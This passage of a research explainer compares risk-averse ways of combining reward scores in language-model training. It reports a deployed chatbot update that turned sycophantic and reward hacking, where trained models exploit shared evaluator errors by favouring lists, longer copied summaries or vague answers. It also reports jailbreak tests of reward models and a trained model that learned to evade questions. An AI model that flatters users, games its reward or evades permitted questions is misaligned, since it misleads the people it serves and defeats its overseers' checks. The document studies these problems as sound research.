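| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

The researchers made the hidden context stronger than it is in the original data. Most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so a model could infer from the prompt which criterion a rater had used. To prevent this, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the human rater, the two agreed only 63% of the time, so some of the variation within outputs is probably noise.

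The *r*² values are comparable only within a column. The categorical version's training included a small bonus for spreading probability over several scores, which may partly explain its lower values.

A learned distribution differs from the true score profile because comparisons do not measure how much the low-income students gain. If the data contain only the two outputs in the grant example, the bell-curve version can reproduce the 20% win rate of the output that mentions the grant only by giving it a lower mean than the one that omits it. A developer who ranked outputs by these means and ignored the spread would still leave out the grant.

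Zhang and colleagues later trained reward models on every rater's answer to predict a mean and a variance, and used them to find pairs on which raters disagreed. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, these models scored 0.16 higher than ordinary reward models. But a single bell curve cannot show that raters fall into two camps. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) simulated four groups of raters and found that distributional preference learning detected the uncertainty but could not separate the groups.

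*Diffusion Reward Models* addresses this limitation with a method borrowed from image generation. The model refines random noise step by step into a score. Repeating this many times produces a distribution, which can take any shape. In tests against repeated human ratings, the distributions had more peaks when raters disagreed more. A developer can calculate an average, a variance or a quantile from the sampled scores.

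However, this model learns from target scores, which comparisons do not supply. The researchers therefore assign a fixed positive score to every chosen response and an equal negative score to every rejected one. In the grant example, a mention would get the positive score in 20% of comparisons and the negative score in the rest. The model could learn that a fifth of raters favour the mention, but the targets would not show that these raters care ten times as much.

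Other researchers apply the same formulas to spread that comes from missing data rather than disagreement. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations*, train a system to maximise CVaR over a learned distribution of scores. This distribution is wide where raters have made few comparisons and narrows as votes accumulate. In their illustration, a robot chooses a longer route that raters have compared often over a shorter one they have rarely seen. A developer who sees only a low final score cannot tell whether it is a sign of missing data, as it is here, or of disagreement, as it is under distributional preference learning.

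### When a higher score counts against an output

Unlike the other rules, the variance penalty also penalises high scores. Suppose everyone gives output A a 5, while 80% of people give output B a 5 and the other 20% give it a 10. The penalty counts the 10s against B, even though nobody is worse off with B than with A.

| Rule | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 5 | 6 |
| Worst case | 5 | 5 |
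| CVaR, worst 10% | 5 | 5 |
| Soft minimum, *k* = 1 | 5 | 5.22 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | 5 | 4 |

B's variance is 4, so the penalty of 2 outweighs the one-point gain in the average. The worst-case rule and CVaR give A and B the same score, so only the variance penalty ranks B below A.

Raising one group's score slightly changes the penalised score by the group's weight times

$$1 - 2\lambda\big(u(a,z) - \bar{u}(a)\big)$$

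This is negative when the group's score is more than 1/(2λ) above the average. With λ at 0.5, that threshold is one point. B would score highest if the 20% gave it 6.25. It would tie with A at 7.5 and lose to A above that.

The rule can also make the assistant stop mentioning the grant because the grant has become more useful. With λ at 0.05, the mention scores +0.23 and the assistant includes it. If the grant were worth +20 to each low-income student instead of +10, the average would rise to 3.2, but the variance would rise to 70.56, so the score would fall to −0.33 and the assistant would leave the mention out.

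Economists know this problem well, because investors have long chosen between portfolios by taking the average return minus a multiple of its variance. In *Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences*, Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues (2004) compare an investment that pays 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability to one that pays 1, 2, 3 or 5. With λ at 1, the first scores 1.25 and the second scores 0.56, although it never pays less. The 2009 journal version describes such preferences as not economically meaningful where they are not monotone, that is, where they can rank more below less.

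Maccheroni and colleagues also show how the error grows under optimisation. In their example, an investor divides money between a safe asset and a risky one, and may borrow to buy more of the risky one. They raise the risky asset's best payoff, which has a 10% probability, from 1.05 to 3 and leave its other payoffs unchanged. The investor's best holding of the risky asset under the variance penalty then falls from 2.08 times their wealth to 0.06 times.

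Their remedy caps the highest scores before calculating the penalty. The cap is the highest level at which no score is more than 1/(2λ) above the new average. For output B, with λ at 0.5, the cap is 6.25 and the corrected score is 5.125, which puts B ahead of A. In the investment example, the corrected holding settles at 1.84 times the investor's wealth however high the best payoff goes.

The correction hardly changes whether the assistant mentions the grant. With λ at 0.5, the mention's score rises from −8.48 to −0.88, which is still too low for the assistant to include it. The largest λ at which the assistant would mention the grant rises only from 0.0620 to 0.0625. Removing the penalty on high scores therefore does not by itself give a minority's gains enough weight to prevail.

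The corrected rule also gives an option the same score as one that is better only above the cap, as *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (2024) points out. The worst-case rule has a similar weakness, since it scores A and B equally.

A lower quantile can have the same fault as the variance penalty when it is computed from a bell curve. The 0.01 quantile of a bell curve is its mean minus 2.33 standard deviations, so a larger spread lowers it even when the spread comes entirely from high scores. Suppose the bell-curve version of distributional preference learning correctly estimated B's mean as 6 and its standard deviation as 2. B's 0.01 quantile would be 1.35, although nobody scored B below 5. A categorical model that learned the true profile would put the quantile at 5.

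### Coherent risk measures

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of financial risk should have. According to Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, their paper began the systematic study of such measures. Restated for scores, where higher is better, the properties are:

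- Monotonicity: if no judge scores *a* below *b*, then *a* does not rank below *b*.
- Translation: adding a constant to every judge's score adds the same constant to the result.
- Scaling: multiplying every score by a positive number multiplies the result by that number.
- Combination: if each judge's score for two items together is the sum of the separate scores, the result for the pair is at least the sum of the separate results.

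All the rules in this section satisfy translation. Translation covers only adding the same constant to every judge's score, so the worst-case rule still depends on where each person's zero lies.

Quantiles fail the combination property. Suppose one paragraph in an answer harms 0.6% of students, who score it −10, and everyone else scores it +1. A second paragraph does the same to a different 0.6%. The 0.01 quantile of each paragraph is +1, because each harmed group is smaller than 1%. In an answer with both paragraphs, 1.2% of students score −9 and the rest score +2, so the 0.01 quantile is −9. A developer who checked the paragraphs separately would approve both and get an answer that fails the same test. CVaR at 1% is −5.6 for each paragraph and −9 for the pair, so checking the paragraphs separately would reveal the harm.

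The soft minimum fails the scaling property. With *k* at 0.1, a mention of the grant scores +0.43, but if the company multiplied every score by ten, the mention would score −7.8. The rule becomes more cautious as the stakes grow. This may suit a developer who wants more care when more is at stake, but a change of units has the same effect.

The average, the worst-case rule and CVaR have all four properties. Since the average accepts the grant and the worst-case rule rejects it, coherence does not determine how cautious a rule should be. In the table, "strictly monotone" means that the result always rises when any group's score rises and the others stay the same.

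| Rule | Tuning constant | Grant score at an example setting | Monotone | Strictly monotone | Scaling | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | None | +1.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Worst case | None | −1 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lower quantile | Share *q* | −1 (*q* = 1%) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CVaR | Share α; 100% gives the average | −1 (α = 10%) | Yes | Only at 100% | Yes | Yes |
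| Variance penalty | λ; 0 gives the average | −8.48 (λ = 0.5) | Only at 0 | Only at 0 | Only at 0 | Only at 0 |
| Variance penalty with cap | λ; near 0 gives the average | −0.88 (λ = 0.5) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Soft minimum | *k*; near 0 gives the average | −0.78 (*k* = 1) | Yes | Yes | No | No |

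## Outputs that please one objective and fail another

The judges in a score profile may be objectives instead of people. Suppose a developer gives helpfulness and harmlessness equal weight, and a user asks a chatbot for dangerous instructions. With illustrative scores, two possible responses compare like this:

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
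| Detailed dangerous answer | +8 | −6 | +1 | −6 |
| Refusal | −3 | +3 | 0 | −3 |

The average ranks the dangerous answer above the refusal, because the answer scores 11 points higher on helpfulness and only 9 points lower on harmlessness. The worst-case rule ranks the refusal higher. Adding detail to the answer would not change that, because the rule uses only the lowest score, which for this answer is harmlessness. On an ordinary question, a good answer might score +6 on helpfulness and +3 on harmlessness, and both rules would rank it above a refusal.

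The rules disagree again on borderline questions. If someone asks for the maximum safe dose of a painkiller, a harmlessness judge that penalizes anything about overdoses might score a sound answer −4. If the answer scores +8 for helpfulness, its average of +2 beats the refusal's, but the refusal still wins under the worst-case rule.

A developer who knows which objective each comparison used can train one reward model per objective and combine their scores directly. If nobody recorded the objective, the distributional reward models that Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed should give the dangerous answer a wide range of scores, because it beats refusals when raters judge helpfulness and loses to them when raters judge harmlessness. Its low quantiles then fall far below its mean. For bell curves with the means and standard deviations in the table, the 0.01 quantile is −15.3 for the dangerous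 answer and −7.0 for the refusal.

### The 2023 jailbreak test

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a chatbot give a harmful response that its training should prevent. Siththaranjan and colleagues started with a collection of jailbreak responses from ChatGPT and Claude, labelled for good and bad behaviour. They kept the prompts that only one chatbot had answered safely, which left 187 pairs of responses. They then trained reward models, based on the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, on the HH-RLHF comparisons that GPT-3.5 had partly relabelled.

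A reward model's jailbreak rate is the percentage of these prompts for which it scores the harmful response above the safe one. Its helpfulness accuracy is the percentage of comparisons in the HH-RLHF helpfulness test set for which it gives the higher score to the response that human raters found more helpful. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Reward model | Training data | Score used | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
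|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | Single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | Single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | Mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 0.01 quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | Mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical | Both | 0.01 quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

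The model trained only for helpfulness ranked the harmful response first in more than half the pairs, while the model trained only for harmlessness rarely did so but could not identify helpful answers. A model trained on both kinds of comparison was a compromise between the two, but it still ranked the harmful response first in a quarter of the pairs.

Switching from the mean to the 0.01 quantile cut the number of such pairs from 57 to 38 for the mean-and-variance model and from 60 to 25 for the categorical one. Only the rule changes in these comparisons, so they isolate the effect of caution. The gains over the standard model, which made 47 such errors, are smaller because both distributional models did worse than it when using the mean. With the quantile, the mean-and-variance model made only nine fewer errors than the standard model, which could be chance. The categorical model made 22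 fewer, which is harder to attribute to chance, but its helpfulness accuracy was two points below the standard model's with either rule.

The researchers did not train a chatbot on any of these reward models. They expected a chatbot to learn to give whichever response its reward model scored higher, but training for high scores may lead it to harmful responses unlike any in the 187 pairs. The safe and harmful responses in each pair also came from different chatbots, so the scores may partly reflect differences in style. The relabelling also made the hidden conflict between objectives stronger than it is in the original data.

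Helpfulness accuracy cannot show a loss to a small group, because the test labels pool everyone's choices. If the test set included the choice between mentioning the Pell Grant and saying nothing, a reward model that scored silence higher would match 80% of the labels, and one that scored the mention higher would match 20%. Suppressing this valid minority output would raise accuracy. The categorical model's accuracy could have stayed at 66.2% even if a few users were seriously worse off.

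### When the spread does not match the conflict

A low quantile helps only if the spread of scores reflects the conflict between objectives. *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of producing that spread on the same kind of jailbreak test. Both produce many reward models instead of one distribution. Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (B-REx) samples reward models that are plausible if Bradley-Terry noise explains the raters' contradictions. Pareto Optimal Preference Learning (POPL) looks for reward models that each fit a different subset of mutually compatible comparisons.

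For each method, the researchers scored responses first by the mean across the set of reward models and then by the 10th percentile:

| Method | Score used | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-REx | Mean | 28.3% | 67.5% |
| B-REx | 10th percentile | 27.8% | 50.4% |
| POPL | Mean | 17.6% | 66.1% |
| POPL | 10th percentile | 15.0% | 65.7% |

Risk-averse aggregation made B-REx useless for judging helpfulness and hardly changed its jailbreak rate. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues attribute the failure to the Bradley-Terry assumption, which does not allow for preferences that really conflict. In a small artificial test with two opposed groups, B-REx had also found a suitable reward model for only one of them.

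POPL's mean had a lower jailbreak rate than even the mean-and-variance model's 0.01 quantile, so most of POPL's advantage over that model did not come from risk aversion. POPL's mean counts each reward model in the set equally, regardless of what share of the comparisons that model fits, so it differs from the raters' average. The categorical model's quantile still had the lowest jailbreak rate among the methods trained on both objectives, at 13.4%, but it and POPL's result use different quantiles, and the gap between them is small for a test of this size. Adding POPL takes little compute because it changes only the last layer of an existing reward model. It took less than an hour on one graphics processor. Like the 2023 test, the experiment evaluated only the reward model.

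### Charging more for harm

Later researchers trained language models with risk-averse rules and examined what the models wrote. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrowed an idea from economics: a loaf of bread is worth a great deal to someone who is starving and little to someone who already has plenty. They transformed the harmlessness score *r* before adding it to the helpfulness score. In the version they preferred, the transformed score is

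$$T(r) = \begin{cases} \ln(r+1) & \text{if } r > 0 \\ 2r & \text{if } r \le 0 \end{cases}$$

Each point of harmlessness below zero subtracts two points from the total, while each further point above zero adds less than the one before. In the opening example, the dangerous answer's total falls from +2 to −4 and the refusal's falls from 0 to −1.6, so the refusal wins. Helpfulness can still outweigh harm, but the dangerous answer would now need a helpfulness score above 10.4 to beat the refusal, compared with 6 under the plain sum.

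The researchers trained Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, with separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. They compared it with a baseline trained on the plain sum of the two scores. A language model judged the comparisons, using about 2,000 test dialogues for each objective. Excluding ties, the new model won 75% of the harmlessness comparisons and 52% of the helpfulness comparisons. More than half of the harmlessness comparisons were ties, so the new model was more harmless in about a third of all cases and less harmless in about a ninth.

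Maura-Rivero and colleagues then removed each half of the formula in turn. Without the double penalty for harm, the model won only 7% of the helpfulness comparisons that weren't ties, because it had learned to evade questions. With the double penalty but without the logarithm, it won 65% on harmlessness and 60% on helpfulness.

However, other results in the same paper make it doubtful that the formula caused the improvement. When the formula has neither a double penalty nor a logarithm, changing its threshold only adds a constant to every score, so the ranking of responses stays the same. Yet a model trained with 3 added to its helpfulness scores had the same win rates against the baseline as the preferred version, 75% on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. The harmlessness win rate was 66% after adding 10 to the harmlessness scores, 47% after adding 1 and 67% after subtracting 5. Random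 variation between training runs, or the way the learning algorithm handles added constants, can therefore produce a gain as large as the one the researchers credit to the transformation.

### Up to 17 objectives at once

Montero and colleagues use the term constraint neglect for cases where success on one objective hides failure on another. Their method, Reward-Variance Policy Optimization (RVPO), addresses this problem by combining standardised scores with the soft minimum. They trained each of their main models five times with different random starting points to account for variation between runs.

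Their main experiment used about 20,000 medical prompts, each with its own list of 5 to 17 criteria. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 responses, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each response met each criterion. The constant *k* rose from 0.5 to 2 during training, so the rule began close to an average and became more cautious. The researchers tested the models every 50 steps on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health questions whose scoring its makers had checked against physicians' preferences. The table gives the average of each run's best score, followed by the average score at the end of training:

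| Rule | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of standardised scores | 0.178 / 0.111 | 0.192 / 0.022 | 0.207 / 0.042 |
| Weighted sum of raw scores | 0.179 / 0.064 | 0.213 / 0.035 | 0.232 / 0.039 |
| One overall score from the judge | 0.167 / 0.072 | 0.196 / 0.160 | 0.242 / 0.143 |
| Worst case | 0.180 / 0.136 | 0.190 / 0.041 | 0.243 / 0.157 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 1 | 0.172 / 0.023 | 0.215 / 0.160 | 0.222 / 0.153 |
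| Soft minimum | 0.180 / 0.154 | 0.214 / 0.152 | 0.254 / 0.217 |

Averaging favoured the easier objectives. At seven billion parameters, the models trained on the average of standardised scores reached 43.1% on communication quality at their best but only 12.3% on completeness. In a single run at the same size, the soft minimum improved completeness, accuracy and context awareness, but somewhat reduced communication quality and instruction following.

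The soft minimum's advantage at the best point in training depends on which average it is compared with. Its advantage over the weighted sum of raw scores was 0.001 at the two smaller sizes and 0.022 at the largest. The gaps are much wider at the end of training because most of the averaging models deteriorated badly. A developer who tests a model during training and keeps the best version would therefore benefit less from the soft minimum. In the summary of an earlier version of the paper, Montero and colleagues reported 0.261 for the soft minimum and 0.215 for the standardised average at the largest size, so that advantage changed little in the revision.

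The researchers chose the schedule for *k* using HealthBench scores at seven billion parameters, which favours the soft minimum at that size, and then used the same schedule for the other two sizes. The schedule made a large difference in single runs, where one from 0.5 to 2 ended at 0.204 and one from 1 to 2 ended at zero.

A weighted average may achieve much of the same effect. The medical prompts label each criterion as essential or optional, but standardising a pass-or-fail criterion cancels any weight already applied to it. The standardised average in the table therefore did not reflect these priorities. When Montero and colleagues applied the weights after standardising, a single run of the average ended at 0.213, slightly above the 0.204 from a single run of the soft minimum.

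In another experiment, models learned to call software tools, with one score for making the right call and another for using the required format. Models trained on the average of the two scores stopped improving before they followed the format every time, while those trained on the soft minimum learned it faster and more consistently. On a separate tool-use benchmark, the two groups performed about equally. Both scored 71.9% at 1.5 billion parameters, and at 3 billion, models trained on the average scored 80.7% and those trained on the soft minimum scored 80.4%.

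### Why the soft minimum avoids the variance penalty's flaw

Under a variance penalty, improving an already high score can lower the total. An example based on the medical experiment shows how this could discourage a model from learning something difficult. Suppose only one of the 16 responses meets a hard criterion, and all 16 score the same on nine other criteria. After standardisation, the successful response gets about +3.9 on the hard criterion and the other 15 get about −0.26. All 16 get zero on the other nine criteria.

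| Rule | The one success | Each other response |
|---|---|---|
| Average | +0.39 | −0.03 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 1 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Soft minimum, *k* = 2 | +0.05 | −0.03 |

The soft minimum ranks the only successful response first, but the variance penalty ranks it last, so training with the penalty would make that response less likely. Montero and colleagues show that an objective's influence on the soft minimum is its share of the sum. That share is always positive, so improving one objective while the others stay the same never lowers the soft minimum.

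The gain can still be small. In the example, the successful response leads the others by 0.41 under the average but by only 0.09 under the soft minimum. If one response were the only one to fail the criterion, it would score −2.72, so a lone failure affects the soft minimum far more than a lone success does.

The flaw did not always hurt the variance penalty in practice. The penalty ended well behind the soft minimum at 3 and 14 billion parameters, but slightly ahead at 7 billion.

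### A new reward signal in GPT-4o

The sycophancy update that OpenAI released and withdrew in April 2025 shows the same problem in a deployed system. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* attributes the weakening of the company's primary reward signal to changes that had looked beneficial individually. They included a new signal from users' ratings, better use of memory, and fresher data. The ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

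A weighted average can come to favor flattery through a series of changes that each look safe. Suppose a flattering answer scores −2 on the primary signal and +4 on signals based on users' reactions, while a plain answer scores zero on both. If one change moves 20% of the weight from the primary signal to users' reactions, the flattering answer scores −0.8 and loses. If a second change moves another 20%, it scores +0.4 and wins. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI's account does not give the weights or the formula. The worst-case rule would give the flattering answer −2 whatever the weights, but that would have helped only if the primary signal continued to penalize flattery.

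OpenAI's tests before the release had a related weakness. The company gives a new model to a small number of users and compares totals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. Users who liked being flattered would have raised some of the same ratings that the update was training the model to earn. OpenAI also has people try each model before launch, in what it calls "vibe checks", to look for problems that automated tests and user trials might miss (quoted in Willison, 2025). Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reports that expert testers had raised concerns about the model's behaviour and that the company released the update anyway.

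OpenAI said in its first statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would change how it collects and uses feedback to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily.

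## Reward models that make mistakes

Several reward models trained for the same task all estimate the same quantity. If one gives a response +10 and another gives it −1, at least one of them is wrong. Applied to these models, a risk-averse rule guards against errors, and no person or objective loses out when it ignores a mistaken high score.

The errors matter because training favours responses with high scores. Reward hacking, also called overoptimisation, means raising the learned score by exploiting its errors, without raising the quality it is meant to measure. It doesn't require intent. A developer who generates many responses and keeps the highest-scoring one selects for both quality and errors that inflate the score.

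Suppose all the responses to a prompt are equally good, and the reward model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The top-scoring response is then overrated by an average of 1.5 points when there are 10 responses, 2.5 when there are 100, and 3.2 when there are 1,000. If the responses' true quality varies as much as the errors do, half of the top response's lead is real and half is error, so a wider search still improves the result. True quality starts to fall when the errors are largest among unusual responses, which a wide search or long training is more likely to reach.

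### When the minimum helps

An ensemble of five reward models can produce the same scores as the grant example. Suppose a worthless response gets +10 from one faulty model and −1 from the other four, while a decent response gets zero from all five. Averaging ranks the worthless response first, at +1.2, and the worst-case rule ranks the decent one first. The worst-case rule is right here because the +10 is a mistake, whereas in the grant example it was a real benefit to low-income students.

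As Coste and colleagues point out, the minimum is safe as long as at least one model does not overrate the response. Suppose each of the five models has a 10% chance of badly overrating a given response. If their errors are independent, all five will overrate the same response once in 100,000 responses. If they all make the same errors, this will happen once in ten. The minimum therefore protects better when the models' errors differ more, and adding models that repeat the same errors does not help.

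The minimum also passes on every error in which a model underrates a response. If each of five models has a 10% chance of badly underrating a sound response, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 41%. The median, or middle score, is badly wrong only when at least three models err in the same direction, which happens less than 1% of the time.

### The 2023 gold-model test

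Coste and colleagues ran the first study of ensembles as a defence against overoptimisation in language models. They followed a design by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for human judgement. Because the gold model can score any response, researchers can see when the learned score diverges from the gold score.

A language model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote two responses to each of 46,000 prompts, and the gold model, which had seven billion parameters, picked the better one. The researchers trained five much smaller reward models on these picks, most often with 44 million parameters each. The five differed only in their random seed, which changed the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the data. In a second version of the test, the researchers reversed 25% of the picks at random to imitate how often human raters disagree.

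They then optimised against the ensemble in two ways. The first was best-of-*n* sampling, in which the language model writes *n* responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The researchers sampled up to 12,500 responses per prompt, which took about 700 hours on a high-end graphics processor for 1,000 prompts. The second was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the language model itself in small steps.

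In best-of-*n* sampling with clean labels, averaging did as well as the two cautious rules, the minimum and the variance penalty. All three raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single reward model, and none was overoptimised. With noisy labels, the gain from using an ensemble rose to as much as 75%. But the gold score under averaging eventually began to fall as *n* grew, while under the minimum and the variance penalty it did not fall.

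Under PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty, the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, based on how far the two models' output probabilities differ. A penalty weight of 0.01 was enough, with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model trained on noisy labels needed a weight of 0.2, which limited performance considerably. In the ideal case described earlier, a weight of 0.2 corresponds to a training strength β of 5, and a weight of 0.01 to a β of 100. The cautious rules therefore allowed much stronger optimisation before the result got worse.

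Averaging seems to have failed because it moved the language model towards responses that only some of the reward models overrated. When the researchers trained with PPO on noisy labels, the variance among the five reward models' scores grew about 2.5 times under averaging but only about 20% under the variance penalty. Ensembles of four or five models did noticeably better than ensembles of three, with little difference between four and five.

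### Errors that every member shares

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less favourable conclusion about ensembles. They used comparisons made by people and varied how different the reward models were from one another.

The Google researchers trained five base language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then finetuned each one into five reward models using different random seeds. A "pretrain ensemble" combines five reward models with different base models, while a "finetune ensemble" combines five that share a base model, as Coste and colleagues had done. The 25 reward models for each task and size had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, the usual test. For summaries at the largest size, accuracy averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two reward models with different base models each chose the best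 of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time.

Before combining the scores, Eisenstein and colleagues had to give the reward models a common zero point. Different zero points do not change which response has the highest average, but they can make the minimum and the median meaningless, because the model with the lowest zero point may give every response the lowest score of any model. The researchers added a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

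In best-of-*n* sampling for summaries with the largest reward models, the summaries chosen by averaging rewards across the pretrain ensemble beat the starting model's outputs 90% of the time. The win rate was 87.3% with the finetune ensemble, also averaged, and 85.3% with a single reward model.

The aggregation rule mattered less than the diversity of the ensemble's members. Eisenstein and colleagues compared the mean, the median, the mean minus one standard deviation, and the minimum. The differences were small, with the mean usually at or near the top and the minimum worse overall. The cautious rules did slightly better only with the smaller reward models on the summary task. Part of the contrast with Coste and colleagues' results may come from the amount of search, since Eisenstein and colleagues chose among at most 64 responses, while Coste and colleagues chose among up to 12,500.

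Reinforcement learning moved the language model much further from its starting point than best-of-*n* sampling did, and then reward hacking appeared. Scores from a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons fell while the training score kept rising. This happened most with single reward models and least with pretrain ensembles. An evaluator trained on the same data can share the errors it is supposed to detect, and the researchers found more reward hacking when they used a separate language model that had not learned from those comparisons.

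The researchers then looked for shared errors and found five changes in the outputs that every member of the ensemble wrongly rewarded. When they trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of answers in list format rose to about 50%, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the human comparisons. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original text. When the researchers trained for factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary has fewer ways to be wrong.

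Eisenstein and colleagues explain this by noting that reward models in an ensemble tend to differ most on close decisions about familiar outputs. On outputs far from the training data, the models may all wrongly extend the same pattern, so their scores agree closely where they are least reliable. The researchers ran this check with averaging, but taking the minimum score would not have helped much, because no model in the ensemble gave these outputs a low score.

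Training several base models takes a lot of compute, so later researchers have mostly looked for ensembles that need less. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews several designs. One puts several scoring layers on a single shared model. Another gives each member its own LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable parameters, and one comparison found that this worked better against reward hacking than separate scoring layers. A third averages the parameters of several reward models to make one model. Eisenstein and colleagues found that diversity among base models helped most in their tests, but they note that the adapter and parameter-averaging methods they knew of all start from a single base model.

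### How many judges an ensemble is worth

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much protection a shared error removes. They write each judge's score as the true quality of the response plus an error. Suppose there are *J* judges, each judge's error has variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The variance of the error in the ensemble's average is then

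$$\text{Var}(\bar{e}) = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and five judges cut the variance to a fifth. If the errors are identical, ρ is 1 and averaging achieves nothing. The same formula gives an effective number of judges, meaning the number of independent judges whose average would be equally reliable:

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

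Five judges with an error correlation of ρ = 0.5 count as about 1.67 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation helps very little, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

Afrin and Shihab also show how the remaining error grows with search. Suppose a developer draws *K* responses and keeps the one with the highest average score. If the errors are no more prone to extremes than a bell curve, the expected overstatement of the winner's quality is at most

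$$\sqrt{2\,\text{Var}(\bar{e})\,\ln K}$$

plus a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt and so does not affect the choice. The winner's true quality falls short of the best available response by at most twice this amount on average. The table applies these formulas to judges whose errors each have a variance of 1. Disagreement is the expected variance of the judges' scores for one response.

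| Judges | Error correlation | Effective number | Disagreement | Bound, best of 32 | Bound, best of 12,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1 | 0 | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.80 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.67 | 0.40 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 1.09 | 0.08 | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.98 | 0.50 | 1.9 | 3.1 |

The bound grows slowly with the number of responses searched. Going from 32 to 12,500 raises it by 65%. But it is only an upper limit, so the actual error may be smaller. It also assumes that the judges' errors keep the same pattern during the search, which may fail when a language model is trained on their scores, as in reinforcement learning.

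Disagreement among judges is a poor measure of how unreliable their average is. In the ensembles of five, the judges disagree most when their errors are independent, which is when their average is most reliable. They hardly disagree when the correlation between their errors is 0.9, although their average is then little more reliable than a single judge. A variance penalty would therefore subtract most when the errors are independent and least when they are highly correlated.

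No calculation on the scores can correct an error that all the reward models share. If all five models give +3 to an answer in list format, the answer may be worth +3, or it may be worth nothing and every model may overrate it by three points. The scores are identical in both cases. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general by adding any amount to the true quality of a response and subtracting it from every model's error, which leaves all the scores unchanged. Risk-averse rules have the same problem, because overrating by three points across all the models raises the minimum by three points, just as it raises the average.

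A developer therefore needs evidence from outside the ensemble. If the developer checks the ensemble against one stronger judge, that judge's mistakes look exactly like an error shared by the whole ensemble. Two outside judges can solve this if their mistakes are unrelated, because then only the ensemble's error appears in both comparisons. Afrin and Shihab tried two reward models from different families as the outside judges. The two models' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems, but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, which have no exact answer to check against.

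The researchers also compared aggregation rules on mathematics problems with known answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems, and five reward models scored them. At least one answer was correct for 44 of the problems. The best single reward model chose a correct answer for 9 problems, and the average of all five did so for 12. The minimum, the variance-based penalty, and a weighted average designed to reduce shared error each did so for 13. None of the differences from the plain average was statistically reliable. Across all possible groupings of the reward models, five did about three percentage points better than one. In a separate test, a panel of four reward models was equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

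This result comes from one task and a very weak language model, which solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, so a difference between the rules could easily have gone unnoticed. But like the results of Eisenstein and colleagues, it suggests that with moderate search, having several different reward models helps more than choosing a cautious way to combine them.

### A cautious ensemble without a reward model

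Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model but can also be overoptimised. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) applies the worst-case rule to DPO in a method called pessimistic ensemble based preference optimisation (PEPO).

PEPO splits the comparisons into equal parts that do not overlap and trains one version of the language model on each part. In DPO, a response's implied score depends on how much more likely training has made it, so taking the lowest score amounts to taking the lowest probability. Suppose three versions give one response probabilities of 30%, 25% and 1%, and another response 15%, 12% and 10%. The average favours the first response, but PEPO gives the first a weight of 1% and the second a weight of 10%, so it produces the second ten times as often.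 (This leaves out a correction that puts the versions' scores on a common zero point.)

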